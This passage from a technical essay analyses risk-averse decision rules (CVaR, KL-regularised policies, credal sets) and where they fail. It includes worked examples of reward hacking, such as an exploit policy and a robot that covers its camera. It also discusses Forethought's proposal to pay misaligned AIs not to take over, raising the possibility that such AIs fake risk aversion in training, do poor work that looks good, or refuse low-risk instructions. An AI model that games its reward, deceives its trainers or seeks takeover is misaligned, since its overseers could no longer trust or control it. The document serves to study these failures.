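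Finance provides the most extreme version. An investor can choose how much of each of N assets to hold by minimising CVaR, which banks usually call "expected shortfall", estimated from returns over T past periods. The investor can also short an asset, which means selling borrowed units and profiting if the price falls. *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall* (Kondor, 2014) describes the case where one asset has beaten another in every recorded period. Buying the first and shorting the second would have made money every time, and doubling the position would have doubled the profit. Larger positions therefore lower the estimated CVaR without limit, so no optimal portfolio exists, even if the pattern was pure chance.

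With two assets whose returns are independent and identically distributed, the chance of such a pattern over twelve months is only 1 in 2,048. It rises quickly with the number of assets, because a combination of assets can also beat the others. Suppose CVaR counts only the single worst period and all N assets have independent Gaussian returns with the same distribution. A standard result on random points then gives the probability that no optimum exists:

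$$\frac{1}{2^{T-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{N-2}\binom{T-1}{k}.$$

For 100 assets, this is about 91% with 180 months of data, 50% with 198 and 0.3% with 240. The transition becomes sharp for large portfolios, and Kondor gives the critical ratio of assets to months of data (N/T) as 1/2. As N/T rises towards 1/2, the estimation error grows without limit.

Including more of the tail increases the amount of data the investor needs, because the critical ratio falls as α rises. At α = 1, the investor minimises the estimated average loss, and any difference between two sample averages justifies an unlimited position. The instability therefore comes as much from the absence of a limit on positions as from the risk measure. But minimising variance always gives an optimum when T is greater than N, whereas Kondor reports the instability for every coherent risk measure.

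Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, studied the estimation error when an optimum exists. They conclude that keeping this error reasonably small takes an unrealistically large number of samples, and that for typical portfolios the error makes optimisation "illusory". Large institutions hold hundreds or thousands of assets and adjust them weekly or monthly. With 500 assets, just reaching the critical ratio of 1/2 takes about 1,000 weeks (19 years) of data. These calculations assume independent Gaussian returns from an unchanging distribution, which is a favourable case, and simulations with heavier tails gave worse results. The calculations use a method from statistical physics that has no rigorous proof for this problem, but the results agreed with the paper's simulations throughout.

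Lim, Shanthikumar and Vahn had reached a similar conclusion in 2011, in *Conditional Value-at-Risk in Portfolio Optimization*, where they called CVaR "coherent but fragile". They found that optimisation magnifies errors in the estimated CVaR and mean, which makes the resulting portfolios unreliable even when returns are Gaussian, and more so when they have heavy tails.

A driving agent has no equivalent of an infinite portfolio position. With finitely many policies and bounded costs, an optimum always exists, so only the milder form of the problem carries over, in which the agent tends to choose policies whose recorded tails are better than their true ones. Kondor's remedy for portfolios is regularisation, a penalty on extreme positions that adds information the returns don't contain.

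### Why tail errors grow by 1/α

The factor of ten between the two errors on the clean road was 1/α. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, prove a general version for errors in the transition model. For a fixed policy whose return lies between −B and B, and two transition kernels P and Q,

$$\big|\mathrm{CVaR}^{P}_\alpha - \mathrm{CVaR}^{Q}_\alpha\big| \;\le\; \frac{2B}{\alpha}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\mathrm{TV}(P_h, Q_h)\big].$$

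TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The sum adds this distance over the H steps of a run, averaged over the states and actions that occur under Q.

Their example shows that the factor 1/α can't be removed. In it, a return is 0 with probability p ≤ α and 1 otherwise. Its CVaR is 1 − p/α, so an error of ε in p changes the CVaR by exactly ε/α. On the shortcut at α = 0.10, an error of one percentage point in the crash probability changes the expected cost by 1 and the CVaR by 10.

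Such errors can change decisions. Suppose the true crash probability is 3%. The shortcut's CVaR is then 30, and an agent that minimises CVaR should take the detour, which costs 20. With 100 recorded trips, there is a 19% chance of at most one crash on record. The agent then computes a CVaR of 10 or less and takes the shortcut. An agent that minimises expected cost compares 3 with 20, and would need more than twenty crashes on record to change its mind. It is much less likely to depart from its own criterion because of sampling error. (This doesn't make its criterion the better one.)

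Errors in a learned reward can scale differently with α. In Ni and Lai's setting, the agent learns its reward from people's comparisons between trajectories. When the comparisons are honest, the main part of the performance lost during learning grows only as 1/√α. The adversary in CVaR can put a weight of 1/α on particular trajectories, but its average weight is 1, which limits the total effect of the errors over many episodes. If someone deliberately falsifies comparisons, the full 1/α growth returns.

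Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, ask how much worse the option with the lowest estimated CVaR can be than the truly best one. If all that is known about the costs is a bound on their average (1 + λ)-th power, with λ between 0 and 1, the excess CVaR after n observations shrinks roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, n^{-\lambda/(1+\lambda)} .$$

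They also prove that no method can achieve a better rate for every distribution that satisfies the assumption. Keeping the same accuracy when α drops from 0.5 to 0.05 therefore takes about 100 times as much data for λ = 1, where the average squared cost is bounded, and about 1,000 times as much for λ = 0.5, where the tails can be heavier.

A related result covers a change in the distribution itself. If the same bound on costs holds before and after, the change in CVaR is at most a constant times

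$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\, d_{\mathrm{TV}}^{\,\lambda/(1+\lambda)},$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Again, this can't be improved without stronger assumptions. For λ = 1 and α = 0.10, moving 1% of the probability could change the CVaR by as much as 2.8 times the bound on the root-mean-square cost.

Mulumudi and colleagues also construct a heavy-tailed problem in which changing a single observation can reverse the choice between two options, even though one truly has the lower CVaR. The probability of this falls only slowly as the sample grows. They contrast this with minimising the average, but one enormous loss can also dominate an average when the variance is infinite, so the result is a reason for caution about heavy tails as much as about CVaR.

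### When the worst case leaves the answer unchanged

Sometimes worst-case training doesn't change the decision at all. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) studied classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category. Each classifier was trained to minimise its worst expected loss over all distributions within a given φ-divergence of the training distribution.

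Their first theorem concerns the error rate, where each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. It shows that a classifier with a lower error rate on the training distribution also has a lower worst-case error rate, as long as that worst case is below 100%. The adversary can only reweight two kinds of example, the ones the classifier gets wrong and the ones it gets right, so the total weight it can put on the mistakes depends only on how common they are.

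Under CVaR, the worst-case error rate is the ordinary error rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 100%. At α = 0.10, classifiers with error rates of 4% and 6% have worst cases of 40% and 60%, so their order is unchanged. At α = 0.04, both have a worst case of 100%, so CVaR ranks them equally. The same is true for an agent choosing between roads where a crash costs 100 and a safe trip costs 0. At any α, minimising CVaR either picks the road with the lowest crash probability, as minimising the average does, or leaves a tie. Risk aversion changed the decision in earlier examples because the detour had a third cost, 20.

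Practitioners train classifiers on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as the logistic loss. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers this case under strong conditions. It assumes that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and can use any measurable function as its classifier. It also assumes that the loss belongs to a class that includes the usual ones, and that the function defining the divergence is differentiable, which rules out the hard limit behind CVaR. Under these conditions, worst-case training leads to the same predictions as the best ordinary classifier for the training distribution, at least wherever the worst-case distribution has any weight.

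A third theorem drops the assumptions of unlimited data and unlimited choice of functions. For models with a single numerical output, any stationary point of worst-case training (a point where the gradient is zero) is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss, which penalises large errors more heavily. A steeper loss makes a classifier more sensitive to outliers and does not necessarily lower its error rate after a change in the distribution. In regression, however, the training loss can be the same as the loss used to judge the model later, and worst-case training may then protect against the change in distribution.

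The conclusion about error rates also assumes that the classifier doesn't randomise. Suppose two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of examples, with no overlap. At α = 0.10, each has a worst-case error rate of 100%. If a coin flip decides which one to use on each example, and the adversary has to choose the weights before the flip, the worst case is 50%. The average error rate is still 10%, so minimising CVaR favours the randomised classifier, while minimising average error does not.

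To fix this, Hu and colleagues restrict the adversary. The user sorts the data into groups, for example by class or by source, and the adversary can change only the proportions of the groups. On a dataset of census records grouped by class, this lowered the worst-case error rate over changes in the proportions from 30.4% to 19.1%, while the ordinary error rate rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The unrestricted adversary had almost no effect, with rates of 30.4% and 15.4%. Across the test's eight datasets, unrestricted worst-case training gave a higher worst-case error rate than ordinary training on five, a lower one on two and the same on one. The restricted version works when the user knows which changes are likely, but the user can't learn that from the training data alone.

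### From a measured gain to a certificate

The MuJoCo experiments measured a gain on changes that the researchers chose. They tested a heavier body and a slippery floor separately, so the good results don't establish what happens when both change at once, or when a joint sticks. The experiments also don't certify robustness, because there is no proved bound over a stated set of physical conditions. The researchers name a test on real hardware as a natural next step.

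Tests can support a certificate if the test conditions arise in the same way as the real ones. Chow and colleagues' risk-averse planner failed in 5 of 400 runs on randomly altered maps. If those runs had been independent, they would support, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 2.6% on maps altered by the same procedure. The evidence is weaker than that because the runs shared only 20 maps. The same calculation would work for a risk-neutral planner, because the bound would come from the tests. Using the test results to choose the planner would invalidate the bound by reintroducing the selection effect.

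An agent can perform well even when its guarantee has failed. Ni and Lai simulated an adversary that reversed some of the comparisons the agent learned from. An agent that ignored this possibility could lose less over 6,000 episodes than agents that allowed for it. Yet with 80 reversed comparisons and known transitions, its set of plausible rewards excluded the true reward at some point in all ten trials.

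## Why a wrong reward stays wrong under risk aversion

An agent can know the exact odds of every outcome and still do harm, because its reward may not be what its designers meant. Let $\hat r(\omega)$ be the proxy return of an outcome ω and $r^*(\omega)$ its true return. For returns, where the bad tail is the lower one, the dual formula for CVaR becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat r) = \min_{\xi}\; \sum_\omega \hat P(\omega)\,\xi(\omega)\,\hat r(\omega), \qquad 0 \le \xi(\omega) \le \frac1\alpha, \quad \sum_\omega \hat P(\omega)\,\xi(\omega) = 1 .$$

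The adversary chooses only ξ, the factor that multiplies each probability. The proxy returns stay fixed, and the true returns don't appear in the formula. Two tasks with the same model, risk level and proxy reward therefore lead to the same policy, even if their true rewards are opposites.

### An honest policy and an exploit

Suppose an agent has an exactly correct model and can choose between two policies. The honest policy does the task and has a return of 10 with probability 0.9 and 4 with probability 0.1, on both the proxy and the true reward. The exploit scores well without achieving what the designers wanted, with a certain proxy return of 9 and a true return of −50. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mentions a real exploit, in which an agent in a racing game reached a high score without completing the course.

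| Policy | Average proxy return | CVaR of proxy return at α = 0.10 | Average true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 9.4 | 4 | 9.4 |
| Exploit | 9 | 9 | −50 |

The risk-neutral agent chooses the honest policy, but the agent that maximises CVaR chooses the exploit, even without extreme risk aversion. For α of at least 0.10, the CVaR of the honest policy is 10 − 0.6/α, so the agent prefers the exploit at every α below 0.6.

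The CVaR bound still holds. Under every model in the ambiguity set, the exploit's expected proxy return is at least 9, but its true return is −50.

Exploits with a guaranteed return are easy to imagine, because the reward for honest work depends on things the agent doesn't control, and an exploit can remove that dependence. A cleaning robot rewarded for how little dirt its camera sees will sometimes miss a spot when it cleans, but if it covers the camera, it gets the full reward every time.

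Risk aversion helps in other cases. Suppose the exploit has a proxy return of 11 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, perhaps because a supervisor sometimes notices and cancels the reward. Its average is 9.9, so the risk-neutral agent now chooses it. Its CVaR at α = 0.10 is 0, so the risk-averse agent stays honest, as it would at any α below 0.5. Designers can encourage honesty with random inspections, if the penalty counts in the proxy reward and the inspectors would recognise the exploit. But the agent avoids the exploit only because the exploit's proxy return varies, so it would also avoid an unusual but excellent solution with the same proxy returns.

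The same is true of harm that a cost function leaves out, such as the injury to the bystander on the shortcut. At α = 0.04 the agent takes the detour because of the recorded cost of a crash, which also spares the bystander. Now suppose the recorded cost of a crash is right, but the detour passes a school and does unrecorded harm worth 200 on every trip. The agent still takes the detour, at a true cost of 220, even though the shortcut's true cost averages 1. Risk aversion reduces unrecorded harm only where that harm tends to occur together with a high recorded cost.

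### Moving the weights onto the reward

In the dual formula for CVaR, ξ multiplies both the probability and the return, so it can be grouped with either. Grouping it with the return gives a rescaled reward $r'(\omega) = \xi(\omega)\,\hat r(\omega)$, and CVaR is then the worst average, under the unchanged model, over a set of reward functions. If the true reward is in this set and the model is right, the expected true return is at least the CVaR.

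This is correct, but the set is odd. For the honest policy at α = 0.10, the worst case has ξ = 0 for the usual outcome and ξ = 10 for the bad one, so the rescaled returns are 0 and 40, which average 4. On this reading, the agent prepares for the possibility that its designers value success at 0 and failure at 40.

The set also leaves out the errors that matter most. To turn the exploit's proxy return of 9 into its true return of −50, ξ would have to be about −5.6, but ξ is never negative. Multiplying a proxy return of 0 by any ξ still gives 0, so the set can't represent a harm that the designers scored as 0.

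The limit on signs depends on where the designers put zero. If they subtract 10 from every return, the agent's choices don't change, but the exploit now has a proxy return of −1 and a true return of −60. Multiplying the proxy return by a positive weight of 60 would give the true return, but no risk level allows this because the weights must average one. The exploit has the same proxy return in every outcome, so its average stays at −1 however the adversary distributes the weights.

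When the return varies, CVaR leaves a margin for errors in the reward. The honest policy's CVaR is 5.4 below its average, so if the proxy overstated its true value by 5.4 on average, the figure of 4 would still be correct. The exploit has no such margin at any α. A user who knows that the proxy overstates the true return by at most ε in any outcome can subtract ε from the CVaR to get a valid bound, as long as the true model is in the set. For the exploit, ε is 59 and the bound is −50, which is accurate only because the user knew the size of the error.

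### Penalties that guard against some reward errors

There is a duality in which an adversary changes the reward, but it belongs to a different method, called policy regularisation. The agent starts from a reference policy $\pi_0$ and pays a penalty for departing from it:

$$\max_\pi \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \Big\},$$

where D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and a small β means a heavy penalty. Developers of language models use this penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model trained on people's judgments and $\pi_0$ is the language model before this stage of training.

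Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy which is optimal for a regularised objective is also optimal, in the ordinary sense, for a worst-case reward. Their adversary can choose any reward but pays a price for moving away from the given one. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which rewards this adversary can reach. Suppose there is a single decision and the adversary lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a), where a negative Δ means an increase. With a KL penalty, the allowed changes are those that satisfy

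$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\beta \Delta(a)} \le 1 .$$

The proof for one decision is short. Take any policy π and any allowed Δ. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\ln \frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)}\right] \;\le\; \ln \sum_a \pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)} \;\le\; 0 .$$

The left-hand side equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta] - D(\pi\|\pi_0)$, so the adversary can lower the policy's expected reward by at most the penalty, $D(\pi\|\pi_0)/\beta$. The adversary reaches this limit with $\Delta(a) = \tfrac1\beta \ln\big(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a)\big)$. The regularised objective is therefore the policy's lowest expected reward over the set.

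For an action that the reference policy takes with probability 0.01, the constraint at β = 1 gives 0.01 × e^Δ ≤ 1, so Δ, the reduction in its reward, is at most ln 100, or about 4.6. As Δ approaches this bound, the adversary has to raise the rewards of the other actions without limit. If it lowers the action's reward by 4, it has to raise all the others by about 0.78. Brekelmans and colleagues show the same trade-off in a small grid world, where the agent gains 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping in water. In the square beside the pill, the adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the pill and raises the reward for moving towards the water.

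To see how much this protects, suppose the honest action has a reward of 9.4, while an exploit has a proxy reward of 20 and a true reward of −50. The reference policy takes the exploit 1% of the time. At β = 1, the best regularised policy takes it 99.75% of the time. That policy scores 15.4 on the regularised objective, but its true expected reward is about −49.9. In the worst case that the agent prepares for, the exploit's reward falls from 20 to 15.4 and the honest action's reward rises from 9.4 to 15.4.

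This set has the same weakness as the one behind CVaR. It surrounds the reward that the user supplied, and its size depends on β, not on whether that reward is based on a million human judgments or a guess.

The constraint also implies that the average of Δ under the reference policy can't be positive, much as ξ must average one. So no reward in the set gives the reference policy a lower average reward than the given reward does. In the example, the true reward is 70 lower than the given reward for the exploit and the same for the honest action. The average reduction under the reference policy is 0.7, so the true reward is outside the set at every β.

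One can still get a bound by subtracting a constant that depends on the error. If Δ is now the actual difference between the proxy and the true reward, the same argument gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r^*] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \tfrac1\beta D(\pi\|\pi_0) - \tfrac1\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta\Delta}\big].$$

At β = 1 the last term is 65.4 and the bound is −50, which is too low to be useful. At β = 0.05 the last term is 5.6. The best policy then takes the exploit 1.7% of the time, the bound is 4.0 and the true expected reward is 8.4. A heavy penalty protects against this error, mostly by keeping the agent close to the reference policy, whose true expected reward is 8.8. But the user has to know how large the error is and how often the reference policy encounters it to calculate the bound.

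Rewarding a policy for its entropy (its randomness) is equivalent to penalising its KL divergence from a uniform policy, apart from a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, but it does shift the robustness guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues use this shift to explain plots in earlier work by Eysenbach and Levine, which seemed to show that entropy regularisation isn't robust even to the original reward and that more of it can reduce robustness. Both conclusions reverse when the constant is removed.

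### Heavy-tailed reward errors

For some errors in the reward, no positive β is small enough to make the bound above finite. Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. Δ is then X, and the last term of the bound is finite only if the average of $e^{\beta X}$ under the reference policy is finite. Kwa and colleagues call X heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential as x grows. In that case, the average is infinite at every positive β. The river whose average level had risen was outside the CVaR set at every risk level for a similar reason.

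Kwa and colleagues prove that the policy itself can fail, not only the bound. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, any gain in true reward over the reference policy vanishes as the divergence approaches zero. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

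The proof works by moving a little probability very far into the tail. For example, suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x above 1, so it exceeds a million with probability 10⁻¹². A policy that raises that probability to 10⁻⁴ increases its average proxy reward by about 200, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is about 0.002. Even at β = 0.05, the penalty is only about 0.035. If the error had an exponential tail with mean 1, raising its average by 200 would require a divergence of about 195.

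Risk aversion would help against this exploit. At α = 0.10, CVaR excludes the best 90% of outcomes, so the agent gains almost nothing from a large reward that occurs once in ten thousand runs. The agent would still prefer an exploit that gives a high reward on every run.

If the error $X$ and the true reward $V$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, then the expected true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The best regularised policy multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, which is $e^{\beta X}$ times $e^{\beta V}$. Because $X$ and $V$ are independent, the first factor doesn't affect the distribution of $V$, and the second shifts it upwards.

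Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give an example in which weaker conditions aren't enough. V has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and is 0 otherwise. The proxy is thus correct on average for every value of V. But outcomes with an extremely high proxy reward almost all owe it to the error, so selecting for them doesn't lead to a high V. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average V as 0. It is actually 1, because the selection still favours the top of the range from −1 to 1, but it stays bounded either way.)

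This example optimises differently, by keeping only outcomes whose proxy reward is above a threshold and then raising the threshold. If the errors are independent and have sufficiently heavy tails, this also ends with no gain in true reward, so the problem isn't specific to the KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for language, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random sequences were ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with a high reward. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 in reward.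 This suggests that the rewards have light tails, though the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts. Light-tailed rewards also make a light-tailed error likely but don't prove it.

The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the bad policies. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but bounding can introduce another error. A trading agent with capped rewards, for instance, gets no extra reward or penalty for gains or losses beyond the cap. Light tails don't guarantee success either. Gao and colleagues found in earlier experiments that optimising small reward models too hard lowers true performance, which Kwa and colleagues attribute to dependence between the error and the true reward.

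### Paying an AI that has the wrong goal

Thornley and MacAskill's *Risk-Averse AIs* (Forethought, 2026) proposes using risk aversion against wrong goals in a way that doesn't depend on either duality. An AI with a goal its developers never intended, such as making paperclips, might try to escape human control and take over because it has little to lose. The paper proposes paying such an AI to cooperate, and training all AIs in advance to be risk-averse about their own resources, such as money and computing power. Developers would still try to give the AI good goals, with risk aversion as a failsafe in case they don't succeed.

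The risk aversion here is diminishing marginal utility. The recommended utility function for an AI with wealth w, in dollars, is

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-aw},$$

which economists call constant absolute risk aversion. With a = 0.01, the AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion would succeed with probability p, and that if it cooperates, its developers will pay it x dollars with probability q. Failure and non-payment both leave it with nothing. Utility never exceeds 1, so rebellion is worth at most p, however much there is to gain. Cooperation is worth q(1 − e^{−ax}). If q is greater than p, the AI prefers to cooperate whenever

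$$x > \frac1a \ln\frac{q}{q-p} .$$

An offer of $394 is enough when p = 0.50 and q = 0.51, and about $81 is enough when q rises to 0.90. Forethought converts the $394 into a wage of about 10 cents a day, assuming the AI discounts future payments by 10% a year. A risk-neutral AI with the same 50% chance of success would have to be offered more than half the universe's resources.

None of this corrects the AI's goal. An AI that wants paperclips still wants them, but cooperating has become its best way of getting some. The utility function has a dual form, since it leads to the exponential formula that Hansen and Sargent interpret as doubt about the model, with θ = 1/a = $100. But the adversary in that formula again changes only probabilities, and the argument for paying AIs doesn't use the dual form.

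The honest-versus-exploit problem can return in this setting. Suppose the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With risk aversion a = 0.01, it cooperates. At any a above about 0.072, it steals, because it values a near-certain small gain more than a 51% chance of the larger payment. Forethought therefore advises against making AIs as risk-averse as possible.

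Both p and q are the AI's own estimates. If it believes that a rebellion would succeed with probability 0.95 and that its developers would pay with probability 0.90, no offer will stop it, even if the real chance of success is 5%. So the failsafe against a wrong goal works only if the AI isn't too wrong about the odds. Forethought accepts that the scheme fails for AIs so powerful that they are nearly certain of success. It hopes to make deals with earlier AIs and use their work to align the later ones. The earlier AIs might suspect that an opportunity to rebel is a test. To make payment credible, Forethought suggests public commitments, legal arrangements and a long record of real payments.

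### Objections to the proposal

Forethought argues that the bound on the AI's utility can keep an outsider from outbidding the developers. If the AI sees a 51% chance of receiving $394 from its developers and at most a 50% chance of receiving anything from an outsider, the outsider can't win it over even by offering the universe. This argument assumes that the AI will trust the developers' promise more than the outsider's.

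The AI might also do poor work that looks good, particularly in alignment research, where quality is hard to judge. Forethought suggests paying once someone can evaluate the work. If that takes five years, the $394 becomes about $633. Delayed payment gives the AI a reason to do good work only if it expects that its developers will eventually be able to recognise it.

Catastrophes pose a harder problem, because an AI that is risk-averse about human welfare may refuse an instruction that carries a tiny risk of disaster, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Paying the AI helps somewhat, because it could spend the money on making a disaster slightly less bad. Forethought calculates that an AI that is 90% confident it can do this would accept an instruction that raises the risk about tenfold. But an instruction might raise a very low initial risk a thousandfold, and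 Forethought concedes that this part of the problem remains. It recommends against combining this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

A commenter on Forethought's newsletter asked whether the scheme would remove warning shots, since an AI might then rebel only once nobody could stop it. The reply was that an AI revealing its misalignment in exchange for payment would have a similar effect without the damage. That may be optimistic, because a failed takeover would probably alarm more people than a laboratory's account of a deal. But waiting for a failed attempt risks a successful takeover.

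The proposal also depends on training working. Developers can train the AI only on small gambles, while the decision that matters has the highest possible stakes. An AI with a hidden goal might also fake risk aversion during training. Forethought argues that risk aversion is an easier target than a good goal because it is simple, and because trainers can calculate which gamble the AI should choose and reward that choice accurately. It also conjectures that the training would change what the AI ultimately values. A well-informed, rational AI that valued paperclips in a risk-neutral way would be risk-neutral about resources too, so training it to be risk-averse about resources must either change its values or make it irrational or misinformed, and the last two would hurt its performance elsewhere in training.

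The first experiments are encouraging but limited. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested whether risk aversion learned at low stakes carries over to astronomically high ones. They used several training methods on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Forethought describes the transfer as substantial but imperfect.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a less direct method on four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote a description of a risk-averse character with a = 0.01, gave it to a copy of the model, and trained the original to respond as that copy would. The training situations were open-ended and left out choices between two gambles with stated probabilities, so that the test format would be new. In one test question, the model has $70,000,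 and the risk-averse answer is to take an 86% chance of winning $28,000 over a 78% chance of winning $890,000. Losing either gamble costs the whole $70,000.

The character was harder to train into the Qwen models than the Gemma models, but the training sometimes transferred well to new formats. On altered versions of the test, the best Qwen versions chose the risk-averse option 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. The 90% and 95% results are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of twelve character descriptions. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question that tested how risk-averse it was. All four models also developed a stronger preference for short-term reward, though they weren't trained to.

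In the sample question, the money is imaginary and the prompt gives the exact probabilities. An AI considering a real rebellion would have to estimate them itself.

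## Guarantees from sets of plausible models and rewards

CVaR and a KL penalty each correspond to a set of models or rewards built around the one the user supplied. The most promising fix is to start from the evidence instead, find the models or rewards consistent with it, and plan for the worst of them.

### An upper limit from clean trips

Suppose the agent has n trips over the shortcut on record, and none ended in a crash. If the crash probability is p, such a record has probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

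$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

the highest crash probability that the record leaves open, at one-sided 95% confidence. After ten trips the limit is 25.9%. The shortcut could then cost up to 25.9 on average, so the agent takes the detour at 20. After 100 trips the limit is 2.95% and the agent takes the shortcut. The switch comes at fourteen trips. The size of the set now depends on the length of the record, and no risk level appears in the formula.

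For the limit to hold, each trip must have the same crash probability, independently of the others, and the next trip must take place under the same conditions. Nobody may restart the count after a crash.

The agent also can't pick a road because its record is clean unless it first widens the limits. With 100 candidate roads, it can allow each limit a 0.05% chance of error instead of 5%. The chance that at least one of the 100 limits is wrong is then at most 5%, whichever road the agent picks. For a road with sixty clean trips, this raises the upper limit on the crash probability from 4.9% to 11.9%. Every road in the earlier example had a true crash probability of 6%, so only the wider limit is correct.

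An agent that follows this rule from the start always takes the detour and records no trips on the shortcut, so it never reaches fourteen. Someone else has to supply the trips, or the agent has to accept a few risky ones. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) describes the same effect in machine maintenance. If an operator always replaces machines early, even many years of records contain no data on what happens when the machines run longer.

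### Counting only relevant evidence

The credal sets of Löhr and colleagues extend this calculation to any number of outcomes and to data that are only partly relevant. A candidate distribution p stays in the set if it makes the data at least a times as likely as the best-fitting distribution $\hat p$ does, where a is a cut-off between 0 and 1. This condition is equivalent to

$$D(\hat p \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/a)}{e},$$

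where D is the KL divergence and e is the amount of evidence, roughly the number of relevant observations. For a clean record, the condition reduces to $(1-p)^e \ge a$. With a = 0.05, the set therefore ends at the same limits as before, 25.9% for e = 10 and 2.95% for e = 100.

To make a prediction for a new case, the method compares a neural network's numerical description of the case with its description of every training example. A nearly identical example counts as a full observation, and a very different one counts for almost nothing. Suppose an agent has 100 clean trips from the summer, and the road is now icy. If each summer trip counts as a tenth of an observation, e falls from 100 to 10 and the limit rises from 2.95% to 25.9%. The agent therefore switches to the detour, a change that a fixed risk level can't produce.

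But this works only if the network's description reflects the ice. If the description leaves out temperature, the summer trips still count in full and the limit stays at 2.95%. Löhr and colleagues say that the method relies on the quality of these descriptions and that its sensitivity to them needs closer study.

They also leave open whether their sets can have formal guarantees like those of conformal prediction, a family of methods whose prediction sets contain the right answer with a stated frequency when new cases resemble old ones. Wilks's theorem connects the cut-off to a confidence level, but only for large samples. For a single unknown probability, the theorem matches a cut-off of about 0.15 to 95% confidence. With a clean record, the real figure is lower, because a crash probability just above the set's upper limit would still produce a clean record about 15% of the time, and the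 set would then miss it.

### One setting for chance and one for ignorance

In the same paper's decision rule, the risk level, τ, determines how much of the tail counts, and the cut-off, a, determines how many models count. For the shortcut, the rule amounts to taking the highest CVaR over the credal set.

With 100 clean trips and both settings at 1, the rule uses the estimated crash probability of 0 and the average cost, so the shortcut has a value of 0. Lowering only τ to 0.10 leaves the value at 0, because the estimated crash probability is still 0. Lowering only a to 0.05 raises the value to 2.95, still well below the cost of the detour. Lowering both raises it to 29.5, and the agent takes the detour. With these settings, it would need 149 clean trips before it took the shortcut.

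Several older rules are special cases. At a = 1, the rule is ordinary CVaR on a point estimate. At τ = 1, it is the maxmin rule of Gilboa and Schmeidler, with a set derived from data instead of preferences. As a approaches 0, every distribution becomes plausible, and the rule depends only on the worst outcome on the list, whatever τ is.

Keeping the settings separate allows each to be justified on its own. A passenger who hates accidents can ask for a low τ, and it should stay low however much data is collected. The cut-off sets the standard of evidence, and with that fixed, the effect of ignorance shrinks as more data is collected.

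### Risk measures over a distribution of models

Another way to represent ignorance is a probability distribution μ over models. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, average over chance within each model and apply a risk measure ρ across the models. They do this at every step, so the long-run cost of taking action a in state s is

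$$C(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \; \rho_{\,p\sim\mu}\Big( \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[\,C(s',a')\,\big] \Big),$$

where c is the immediate cost, γ discounts later costs, and a′ is the action that the policy takes in the next state s′.

They prove that this is equivalent to a worst case over reweightings of μ. The duality theorem applies as before, but the adversary now reweights whole models. The earlier agent gave a 90% chance to a crash probability of 0.5% and a 10% chance to one of 5.5%, so its worst expected cost cannot exceed 5.5 at any risk level. The problem of zero probabilities now arises for models. If the road has iced over and the true crash probability is 30%, the true model is outside the set because μ gave it no weight.

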